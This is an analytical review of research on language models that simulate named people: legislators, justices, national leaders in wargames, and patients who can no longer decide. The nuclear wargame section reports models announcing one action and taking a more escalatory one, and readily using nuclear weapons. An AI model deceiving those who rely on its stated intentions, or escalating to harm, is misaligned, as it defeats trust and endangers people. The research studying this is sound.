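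Helm and colleagues then used the imitations to predict votes. The virtual members wrote posts answering 20 questions about a bill, and a classifier predicted each member's vote from the votes of the members whose answers were most similar. Its median accuracy across 13 pieces of legislation was 87%, but on some of them it was less accurate than predicting that members would follow the party line. The classifier also needed most of the other members' votes on the same bill, so it was filling in missing votes rather than forecasting the result.

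One bill where the party line did better was the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, a large Covid-19 relief package. Helm and colleagues suggest that Republicans knew the Democrats had the votes to pass it, so they had nothing to gain from supporting it even if they liked parts of it. A member's posts may reveal more about how she feels about relief payments than about what her party leaders expect of her when the result is already certain.

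The Federal Reserve personas have the same weakness. A classifier correctly identified which of the 17 personas had written an answer 48% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. It was about 61% accurate at telling a persona's statements from the member's real ones, not far above the 57% it achieved with two sets of real statements. Although the imitations were convincing, their votes on interest rates predicted the committee's decision only slightly better than always predicting "hold".

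### Simulated Supreme Court justices

Lawyers prepare for a hearing in a moot court, a rehearsal in which other people play the judges. Well-funded clients can hire former judges for this, while other lawyers may practise in front of a mirror. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could play particular Supreme Court justices instead. The study looked at what the justices ask rather than how they vote.

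The study used transcripts from 62 cases, divided into 168 sections that each begin with a lawyer's opening statement. A model received the facts, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to produce that justice's next remark. Some simulators were ordinary models with a prompt, which could include a short profile of the justice's legal philosophy or an instruction to pick at logical errors. Others were agents that could take up to ten steps to search the case documents and look up the justice's voting record before answering.

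Law students and researchers compared pairs of remarks and chose the more realistic one. Counting a tie as half a win, the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro won 55.6% of its comparisons and the real justices won 41.1% of theirs. The agent's higher win rate doesn't show that it matched how the justices speak, since real justices make dull remarks about procedure, while the simulators were instructed to test the lawyer's argument at every turn.

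In the second test of realism, the lawyer mocked the court, made political remarks the justice would dislike, or switched to the opposing side. One would expect a real justice to object. Even the best simulators objected to fewer than 40% of the breaches of decorum and fewer than 10% of the political remarks and changes of side. After one lawyer joked that everyone should wear fedoras and smoke cigars in court, a simulated justice asked about the text of the procedural rule.

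Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness by checking whether the simulated questions would prepare a lawyer for the real hearing. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised there, but the best one fully covered only 41%. The best simulators caught more than 80% of the planted errors for seven of ten types of faulty argument, but all of them had difficulty with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples. The simulators also kept to one or two kinds of question, whereas real justices vary their questions, make jokes, and use questions to the lawyer to send messages to each other.

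The study gives little evidence that the simulated justices differ from one another, though a lawyer could find such a tool useful even if they were interchangeable. The 60% figure pools the questions of all nine simulated justices over three runs each, so it doesn't show that the simulated Elena Kagan raised the same issues as the real one. Adding profiles of the justices' philosophies had no noticeable effect on how combative the questions were. One sign of individuality is that GPT-4o asked more neutral questions when playing John Roberts than when playing Samuel Alito, which matches earlier research on the two men. But a lawyer can't tell from this difference in manner how either of them will vote.

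*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked models who ought to win cases in which the judges had disagreed with each other. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 chose the actual winner in 54%, 53% and 46% of cases, about what chance would give. These are old models, and they were giving their own view of the law instead of predicting how a named judge would rule. Still, the result shows how hard contested cases are, and those are the cases in which it matters who the judge is.

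### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would use decisions made after the model's training cutoff in which members of the same party, or judges appointed by the same president, disagreed. The model would predict each person's vote from that person's record. Researchers would then swap the records of two colleagues who voted differently, as with the shuffled survey predictions. If the model had learned something about the individuals, the swap would lower its accuracy.

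The European Parliament has public voting records and enough split votes for such a test. The Supreme Court has fewer split votes, and the Federal Reserve has fewer still. A head of government deciding whether to go to war has no voting colleagues to swap with.

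## Predicting national leaders in a crisis

In January 2025 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spent about two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. According to the article, which also ran as The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the chatbot helps with the profiles that teams of analysts write to predict how leaders will behave. The article contains no accuracy figures, and the agency does not seem to have published any.

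Secrecy may explain that, but Nover pointed out at the time, in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, that the agency wanted the public to know about the chatbot. The agency was trying to persuade technology companies to work with it, and its chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praised the chatbot as an example of quick, cheap development. His praise is not evidence that the virtual leaders behave like the real ones. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in mid-2026 the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology.

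### How analysts profile a leader

Before the Camp David talks of 1978, President Jimmy Carter told CIA analysts that he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities" of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, the leaders of Israel and Egypt. A CIA centre founded by Jerrold Post, a pioneer of political psychology, produced profiles of the two men's ambitions, beliefs and likely reactions under pressure. *Intelligence Advantage*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the CIA's leadership analysis as vital to Carter's diplomacy.

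*Bringing the Leader Back In* (Thiers, 2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, names two standard methods for analysing leaders. Leadership Trait Analysis uses a leader's own words to score traits such as distrust of others and the need for power. Analysts then look at how leaders with similar scores have behaved. For example, those who score high on power and control tend to act assertively. Operational Code Analysis does much the same for beliefs, such as whether the leader sees politics mainly as conflict or as cooperation.

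Both methods place a leader in a group and predict what the group tends to do. That helps a president who has to spend thirteen days negotiating with Sadat, but it is much less useful for predicting whether Sadat will walk out on a given morning, which may depend on something that sets him apart from every other leader with similar scores. Trait scores also seemed to be the least useful kind of information in the tests on ordinary people.

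### Why leaders are a hard case

Suppose a leader has faced three serious crises, and a simulation would have predicted the outcome of each. If leaders in such crises step back from war 80% of the time, a rule that always predicts stepping back has a good chance of the same perfect record:

$$0.8^3 \approx 51\%$$

An ordinary statistical test needs about 140 decisions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from a rule that is right 60% of the time, and no leader has had that many crises.

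Leaders also make many smaller decisions, though, such as whether to attend a summit or dismiss a minister, and many have decades of speeches and interviews on record. An intelligence agency could record the simulation's dated predictions on hundreds of such questions and compare their accuracy with that of always predicting no change. It could also swap two leaders' files, as proposed for legislators, to test whether the simulation captures the individual, but the results would only apply to everyday politics.

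The best argument for predicting a leader's behavior in a crisis that may have no precedent in their career is that the crisis will still have familiar parts, and that a leader's beliefs usually change slowly enough for analysts to notice. In Thiers's example, profiles of Vladimir Putin showed him as fairly cooperative early in his presidency, increasingly frustrated by the time of the 2008 war in Georgia, and markedly more hostile to the West after 2014. Yet before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many analysts assumed that he would not launch such an invasion because it was against Russia's interests. The profiles should have made them less confident, but Putin had been hostile for years, so no one could have predicted from his hostility alone when he would invade or on what scale. Language models might well repeat the analysts' mistake, because they often predict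 that ordinary people will act more rationally than they do.

Private information also makes leaders hard to predict. A leader may start a war because his generals have wrongly told him that it will be over in a week. Their report is a broken leg of the kind Meehl described, and nobody can deduce it from the leader's speeches. The CIA is better placed than an academic because it can put what its spies learn in the prompt, though the prediction would then depend more on the spies' information than on the model.

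Leaders' decisions also depend on the people around them. A president made his past decisions when particular advisers could talk him out of things, so those decisions are a poorer guide once the advisers have gone. Thiers considers it unsurprising that Donald Trump surrounded himself with like-minded people in his second term, because leaders learn in office where the limits on their power lie. A simulation built only from his first term would have had to distinguish the decisions that reflected those limits from the rest. This problem is smaller in a state where one person decides nearly everything, and elsewhere a simulation could include the advisers. However, at least in older models, simulated advisers have imitated real ones poorly.

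### Experts against models

No published study seems to have compared a language model's prediction of what a named leader would do next with the leader's real decision. The nearest evidence comes from wargames, in which players take the roles of decision-makers in an invented crisis.

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research to play a war game. The players, in 48 teams, advised an American president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game by writing out a discussion among six team members and then choosing from the same 21 actions as the human teams.

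GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10, and GPT-4o chose 9. This comparison tests only the equivalent of item-mean fidelity, and it counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as a match.

Lamparth and colleagues then tested whether changing the descriptions of team members changed the teams' simulated choices. They described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or every member as an aggressive sociopath, which should be among the easiest differences to simulate, and found no significant difference in what the teams chose. More realistic differences in age, gender and profession had no significant effect either. The simulated members hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt told them to, which the paper calls "farcical harmony".

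These models are long out of date, and current ones would probably be better at making a pacifist sound like a pacifist. It is unclear whether they would also make the pacifist choose differently, since the simulated central bankers sounded convincing but their votes were still inaccurate.

The experts' own behaviour was moderately predictable from one stage of the game to the next.

| Players | Aggressive in the second stage after aggression in the first (%) | Aggressive in the second stage after de-escalation in the first (%) |
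|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 86 |

A team's first move was therefore somewhat predictive of its second, which is some encouragement for predicting leaders from their records. But most teams of every kind were aggressive in the second stage, whatever they had done in the first, so predicting aggression for every team would have worked well.

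### Students playing countries

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six much newer models with groups of students at American universities. The groups had played countries or organisations in four simulations, which dealt with the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. The models then received the same briefings and chose from the same lists.

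In the first round, the models' agreement with the students ranged from 25% for Grok 4.1 to 54% for Gemini 3. In the second, it ranged from 16% to 33%. Random guessing among three to six options would match the students' choice 17% to 33% of the time, so the models may have done no better than chance in the second round.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models diverge from people as a situation becomes more complex. That may be true, but two features of their design could explain the result more simply. The wildfire simulation had the highest agreement but only one round, so it raised only the first-round average. The students also discussed the results of the first round before starting the second, whereas with the published prompt, a model has to answer both rounds in a single reply, without being told what happened in between.

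Even perfect agreement would have shown only that a model chose what one group of students chose. Only one group played each country, so we can't tell how often a second group would have agreed with the first, and we have no human agreement rate to compare the models' scores with. An MBA student playing China is also predicting what the Chinese leadership would do, probably not very well.

### Models as nuclear leaders

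Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how models behave when they are the leaders themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the heads of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time.

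Payne scored the actions from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with 0 for returning to the starting position. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

The forecasts are most relevant to predicting a leader because each model tried to anticipate one particular opponent whose record it could see. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Even Claude's average error was nearly as large as the 95-point gap between major conventional operations (80) and nuclear posturing (175), though Payne calls the models generally accurate.

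GPT-5.2 escalated further when games had a deadline. In a typical open-ended game, its highest action was nuclear posturing, but with a deadline it typically reached 900, close to the top of the scale. It won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. Opponents that had correctly learned that GPT-5.2 rarely carried out its threats kept expecting restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, and the game's random accidents turned it into all-out war.

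Payne presents another game as a similar failure, but I find it less convincing. Gemini had forecast a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 did choose a "final nuclear warning", which again became all-out war only by accident. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so some of the change may be due to the scenarios and not the time limit. Still, the first game shows how a good record of past behaviour can mislead. GPT-5.2's restraint was real, but it depended on having time left, and no one could have learned that from the earlier turns.

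Nobody has established why the models were so aggressive. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the training text, where writing about nuclear strategy focuses on threats and coercion. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the rules of the game are responsible. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war when the models set their own goals, even after one side had received extra tactical weapons. When that side had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, so they do not claim to have settled the question.

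If they are right, an analyst who simulates a real leader and writes into the persona that he is determined to recover a lost province may have largely decided what the simulated leader will do. But how much the real leader wants the province, and what he would risk for it, is often what the analyst needs to find out.

### Leaders who want to be unpredictable

Unlike a survey participant, a national leader may have a very good reason to mislead anyone building a digital twin of them. Richard Nixon's "madman theory" held that adversaries would give way if they believed he was capable of anything. The economist Thomas Schelling had already analysed the general idea as the "rationality of irrationality", in which someone who seems unable to back down can make others back down first.

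The same thing happened in Payne's games. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini called that reputation "a tool, not just a trait". It treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 also played that leader in some games. The leader's behavior therefore depended on the model as well as the description. An analyst questioning a virtual president should put the same questions to several models, each given the same file. If the answers differ a lot, they come at least partly from the models.

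Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with 72–75% for the other two models. Its opponents found it hard to read, but it won only 4 of its 12 games. Claude did better with selective deception. It nearly always did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced in most of its more serious escalations. Because Claude's honesty in small decisions didn't carry over to large ones, testing a simulated leader on lower-stakes decisions such as summits and dismissals may not show how it would act in a crisis.

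The CIA's publicity could also make leaders harder to predict. Leaders have always known that foreign analysts read their speeches, but now a leader's staff can put those speeches into a commercial model, see what a foreign government's simulation would probably predict, and advise him to do something else. If he chose between two options by tossing a coin, no forecaster could expect to be right more than half the time.

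Few leaders can be that random, because armies need time to move and allies need reassurance. Thiers's stronger reply is that unpredictability can be part of a stable personality. She describes Trump as "predictably unpredictable" and argues that his confrontational approach to China in his first term fitted his competitiveness and distrust. This seems right, but a profile can predict that a leader will prefer confrontation and surprise people without predicting what the surprise will be. Knowing the general tendency is still useful before a negotiation.

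### Different advice for different countries

A simulation may also treat leaders differently because of their nationality. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports a benchmark of 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 questions and answers. Every model tested was more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. The models also generally favoured cooperation, most strongly for the United States and Britain.

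These are recommendations, and a model's advice to Russia may differ from its prediction of what Russia would do. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether a simulated Putin would be too restrained, but it gives analysts a reason to check, for instance by giving the model the same crisis with the countries' names swapped.

The preference for cooperation is hard to reconcile with Payne's games, in which no model conceded anything. It is more consistent with Solopova's simulations, in which the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and avoiding escalation. The studies used different models and very different tasks, so their results may not contradict each other. But it would still be unwise to call language models hawkish or dovish in general, or to correct a simulated leader's answers by a fixed amount.

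### Replaying the Cuban Missile Crisis

Two studies did compare simulations with real leaders' behaviour, but in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. *From Script to Stage* (2025) presents a system that designs social simulations, and tests it by having models play the United States and the Soviet Union over the crisis's thirteen days. A program and another language model assessed how closely the models' actions resembled the historical ones. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), models worked through the crisis as a branching game, and 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did.

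Any modern model's training data includes how that crisis ended, so leakage alone could produce this result. Even without leakage, a program that always predicted de-escalation would score 100% on this one crisis. A fairer historical test would use obscure crises, with names and places changed, in which similar leaders under similar pressure made different choices. Concessions like Khrushchev's decision to withdraw his missiles would be good cases to include, because the models in Payne's games never made any concession.

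### Whether to use such simulations at all

Matlin and Riedl (2026) propose in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame using language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe for a particular use. They don't think ordinary benchmarks can supply that evidence. For now, they would use open-ended wargames only to look for failures in AI systems that might influence decisions.

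They worry most that the same model can both play the leader and decide what happens next. Suppose a model overestimates how well blockades work. Its simulated president orders a blockade, and the same model, acting as referee, rules that the enemy has given in. Nothing in the game can expose the error, and an official reading the summary sees a strategy that succeeded. The other dangers they list include role collapse, which the interchangeable pacifists and sociopaths seem to illustrate, and a failure of strategic imagination.

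In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), Margo Cohen doubts that language models will ever be able to run a matrix wargame, which is built around the players' arguments, the way a professional does. She argues that even a model that imitated human decisions well would not capture how weird individual people are. Human players arrive with grudges and favourites, and they forget things. Cohen considers it a disadvantage that a model draws on far more information than even a well-read official would, because real decision-makers act on what they happen to remember.

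Some digital twins had more knowledge than the people they represented, which supports her point about forgetting. Her "ever" is harder to defend, because someone could give a model only the documents that a leader had seen, or fine-tune it on that leader's past mistakes, and it is too early to say how well this would work. She is also writing about players in a game meant to explore how decisions get made, so her argument doesn't directly address a tool that helps analysts prepare questions about a foreign president.

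The main arguments for using language models in wargames are that they allow more simulations and let more people take part. A wargame with human experts is expensive, and few organisers can afford to repeat one. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that planners could run many more simulations with models, but cautions that crisis bargaining often depends on seeing the opponent's point of view or slowing things down. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that cheaper games would let more people take part and so bring a wider range of ideas into foreign policy. Researchers can also vary one condition at a time, which they can't do with real crises. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, letting the players send public messages made mutual first strikes less common.

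None of these uses requires the simulation to be right about a particular leader. An analyst might ask a virtual president for ten reasons to reject a ceasefire, find two she hadn't considered, and look for evidence of them. If both turn out to be wrong, she has lost only the few hours she spent checking. I think this is a sensible use of the CIA's chatbot, and that "simulations should only generate hypotheses" is a good reply as long as people keep to it.

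It may be hard to keep to, because a virtual president answers in the first person and sounds confident. Ten runs that all end in retreat can also look like ten pieces of evidence, when they may only reflect one model's tendency to produce that outcome. Before anyone relies on such answers as predictions, the agency should record them with dates and probabilities and compare them with its human analysts' forecasts, which it could do without publishing anything. Foreign leaders eventually act, so the agency can check whether it was right, unlike a doctor predicting the wishes of a patient who will never be able to state them.

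## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

Suppose the retired teacher who would hate a surprise party has a severe stroke. She is unconscious and on a ventilator, and if she survives she will probably need constant care. Her doctors want to know whether to keep treating her, and she has left no instructions.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not decide for themselves when an important decision was due. A surrogate, usually a relative, then decides for the patient and should use substituted judgement, which means deciding as she would have if she were able to. Any wishes she expressed beforehand take priority. Ideally, she recorded them in an advance directive, a document that says which treatments she would accept or who should decide for her. If nobody knows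 anything about her values, the surrogate goes by her best interests.

A population average cannot meet this standard by itself. If 65% of people like the teacher want doctors to restart their hearts, a hospital that tries to resuscitate all of them will act against the wishes of the other 35%. The average may still be the best guess when there is no other evidence. But some critics argue that even a correct guess would not respect the teacher if it were based on her age and education, because those are not her reasons for wanting what she wants.

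### How well relatives predict

In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes. In these studies, researchers asked people which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, then asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. The surrogates were right in about 68% of cases. People may want something different in a real coma from what they said they would want in a hypothetical one, but a comatose patient cannot confirm the surrogate's prediction.

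People also change their minds about end-of-life care. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which only about 70% of preferences were stable over time. A person's own earlier answer may therefore be hardly better than a relative's guess, although the figures for the two come from different studies and may not be strictly comparable.

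What the 70% means for prediction depends on why the answers change. Suppose that everyone has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability $q$. Two answers from the same person then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.70, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 0.82$$

Somebody who knew everyone's usual answer would match any single answer about 82% of the time, which would be the test-retest ceiling. If answers change because people really change their minds, a prediction based on current information could exceed that ceiling, but old letters and directives would be poorer guides.

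### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and attitudes, and ask what treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, her doctor would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a particular treatment. The family could discuss the result, or the hospital could follow it unless the surrogate objected. Under a stricter version, the hospital would follow it unless somebody had a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

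*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people. Of these, 78.9% wanted such a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% did not.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version based on the patient's own data in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would fine-tune a language model on her emails, blog posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions, and perhaps on her answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. They would train it further on the sources that seem most important. If she lost capacity, her doctors or family would describe the situation to the model and ask what she would want.

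The first predictor uses only the teacher's age (67), widowhood, education and religion, while the second uses her letters. The letters might make the prediction more accurate, but this is still a hypothesis, as *Patient preference predictors revisited* points out. Hundreds of personal answers only slightly improved the digital twins of survey participants.

### Read the record, or guess

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor cannot do its job. ("P4" is its usual abbreviation.) Her argument has three premises:

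1. Either the patient's record contains evidence of what she would want in this situation, or it does not.
2. If it does, her family and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves.
3. If it does not, the model fills the gap with population patterns from its general training, which is what the personalised version was meant to avoid.

It follows that the predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful.

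To support the second premise, Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but completely paralysed. A month earlier, she had told a close friend in a long online conversation that she could think of nothing worse than that. A model fine-tuned on her messages might correctly answer that she would refuse life support. But fine-tuning discards most of what the conversation shows about when she said it, to whom, and how seriously.

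In another version, Alice has spent most of her life in a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and has often repeated this view. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the view that appears most often, which may no longer be Alice's.

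The failure in the third premise is more dangerous. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the model would still answer, possibly in her style, and her family could easily mistake that style for evidence of her wishes.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's messages and records for passages close in meaning to the doctor's question. It would then show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them. She admits that this could expose private matters, such as an affair, and that the search could miss something. Sorting the passages also requires judgement, so the retriever would not be entirely neutral.

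### Evidence between the two cases

Suppose nothing the teacher wrote mentions life support. But she once cut short a stay with her sister because she hated being looked after, she went back to work five days after an operation, and she told a friend how much she pitied a neighbour in a nursing home. None of this settles what she would want now. Suppose also that 35% of people like her would refuse long-term life support, and that each such clue is one and a half times as common among people who would refuse as among people who would accept. After $n$ independent clues,

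$$\text{odds that she would refuse} = \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

One clue raises the probability from 35% to 45%, which is little help. Six clues raise it to 86%.

The calculation depends heavily on the clues being independent. If all six come from the same dislike of fuss, together they may provide little more evidence than one, and anyone who counts them separately will be far too confident. Still, a record can contain useful evidence without stating the patient's wish, so Marchegiani's two cases cover everything only if "evidence" includes weak clues. If it does, somebody has to combine the clues as well as read the record. Her sample search for Alice returns clues of this kind, including an organ donor registration and a remark that faith is a big part of who Alice is.

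Park's interviews suggest that such clues carry some information, since the interviews improved predictions even on questions whose answers they neither stated nor clearly implied. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested medical choices more directly by having GPT-4 predict which of two donor kidneys a patient would accept. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 80.0% after seeing five. However, the 605 patients were synthetic. Their choices came from a formula fitted to real patients' answers, and real people's choices may be less orderly.

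A language model may also learn less from people's words than one would hope. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), participants chose how to allocate donor hearts, and some explained their choices in writing. Language models given these explanations predicted further choices no better than a simple linear formula based on the choices alone. But that study was about priorities between patients, and people's explanations of their wishes about their own deaths may reveal more.

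The middle cases also weaken the third premise. The figure of one and a half in the calculation must come from other people, because the teacher's case alone can't show how disliking being looked after relates to refusing life support. Her sister also relies on general knowledge when she thinks, "She couldn't stand a week of it, so she'd never stand a nursing home." A prediction can use population patterns and still be about the patient, as long as it starts from what she said and did.

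Marchegiani could reply that a retriever would give the sister all six clues and let her combine them. She may know that the visit ended because of a quarrel, which would make that clue worthless. But Meehl's comparison of formulas with experts suggests that people are often poor at combining many weak clues. A formula might do better, though someone would first have to collect the data to set its weights.

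The second premise is still a good reason to show the family the original passages. A model can also combine the clues without fine-tuning if the passages are in its prompt. Marchegiani objects that years of messages would not fit in a prompt, but this is less of a problem now that some models accept a million tokens and a search tool can select the relevant passages.

### The case for building one anyway

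Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to earlier critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared. Two of those critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had raised something close to Marchegiani's third premise, that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the most common view in its general training. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own data affect the model. That could help if something the patient wrote has too little effect on the model, but it cannot help if the patient never wrote anything relevant.

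The more persuasive argument from Earp and colleagues is that any predictor should be compared with current practice. Surrogates are wrong about what the patient would want about a third of the time and often find the decision very distressing, and some patients have no surrogate. Nobody can be certain what an unconscious patient would have wanted, so demanding certainty would rule out relatives as well as models. Earp and colleagues would leave the decision with the family and doctors and treat the prediction as additional evidence.

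They also suggest that a model could give reasons. It might cite an old email that a patient called John wrote to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke. In it, John said he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could then judge how much the email matters. But this is an argument for retrieval as much as for prediction, and a model that had only seen the email during fine-tuning might misquote it or make one up.

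They base their hopes for accuracy partly on Park's study. They write that if a longer interview about medical values could achieve "something like 85% accuracy", the model would do much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to the participants' own consistency, and the raw agreement was only 69%. That is close to the surrogates' 68%, though the survey answers were harder to guess because the questions usually had more than two options. Marchegiani also mistakes the study's result for plain accuracy.

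### What researchers have tried

Starke and Jox later helped build a predictor. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey answers from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used more detail about personal preferences. All three predicted the participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, measured on people whose answers were not used in training.

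This study compared predictions with people's own answers, but its models were conventional machine learning applied to a questionnaire, not language models trained on someone's letters. They also seem only slightly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, based on the same survey programme, found that 65.2% of older Swiss adults wanted CPR. If the two samples are similar, predicting "yes" for everybody would be right about 65% of the time.

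The same study found that only 9.3% of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chance were more likely to want CPR. A model that matches such answers perfectly will partly be predicting choices based on a misunderstanding. Earp and colleagues say a predictor should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, and not repeat, for example, his past refusal of a drip because he feared needles. That seems right, but it makes accuracy harder to measure, because a person's stated choice may then not be the correct answer.

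In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a study from Singapore, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train a GPT-4o agent to speak for them. Participants first chose the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided in each whether they would want CPR. They saw the agent's recommendation and reasons only after deciding, and then said whether they agreed. Their responses went into the prompt for the next scenario, and the agent's weights never changed.

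The published agreement rate of 86.7% is the share of recommendations that participants accepted after reading the agent's reasons. The table of individual decisions allows a stricter comparison.

| Out of 75 decisions | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted the agent's recommendation after reading it | 65 | 86.7 |
| Recommendation matched the participant's own earlier choice | 56 | 74.7 |
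| Most common choice in that scenario matched the participant's | 53 | 70.7 |

In nine cases, the participant said that the agent's recommendation suited them after having chosen the opposite. The explanation may have helped them think, or they may have deferred to it. An unconscious patient can do neither, so 74.7% is the more relevant figure. Predicting the most common choice would have matched only three fewer decisions, though that method has a slight advantage because each participant's own answer helps determine which choice is most common. In six of the 19 mismatches, the agent recommended against CPR for someone who had asked for it.

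Sim and colleagues designed the workshops to find out how people would want to use such an agent, and 15 people are too few to measure its accuracy well. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, leaves out this context and gives the 86.7% as the agreement between participants and an early prototype. The university is now developing a "patient co-pilot" that learns someone's priorities through scenarios and shows which priorities led to each suggestion.

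Researchers have compared personalised predictions with people's own answers, but apparently not yet for the predictor that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024. In April 2026 they wrote that they had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. They suggest asking people who are close to losing capacity what they would prefer, then comparing their answers with predictions from earlier data. Those who recover could be asked again, although a serious illness may have changed what they want.

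### People who leave few records

The teacher has left decades of letters, but a man who distrusts doctors and settles everything by telephone may have left almost no written record, so a model would have to treat him largely as a typical member of his groups. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, warns that medical records often say too little about the preferences of marginalised patients. Predictions could therefore be least personalised for the people hospitals already know least about.

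The records that do exist can also be misleading. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR. Ahmad attributes this partly to a history of mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A model trained on such orders could learn to use race to predict what a patient wants. Forcing it to recommend these orders equally often for every group could override real differences in what people want, so developers would have to find out why the rates differ.

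Ahmad also considers a wrongful do-not-resuscitate order worse than the opposite error, because it can end the life of somebody who wanted to live, and suggests penalising it more heavily in training. But a model that needs strong evidence before it recommends against CPR will rarely have enough for people with sparse records, so those among them who would have refused CPR are more likely to get it anyway.

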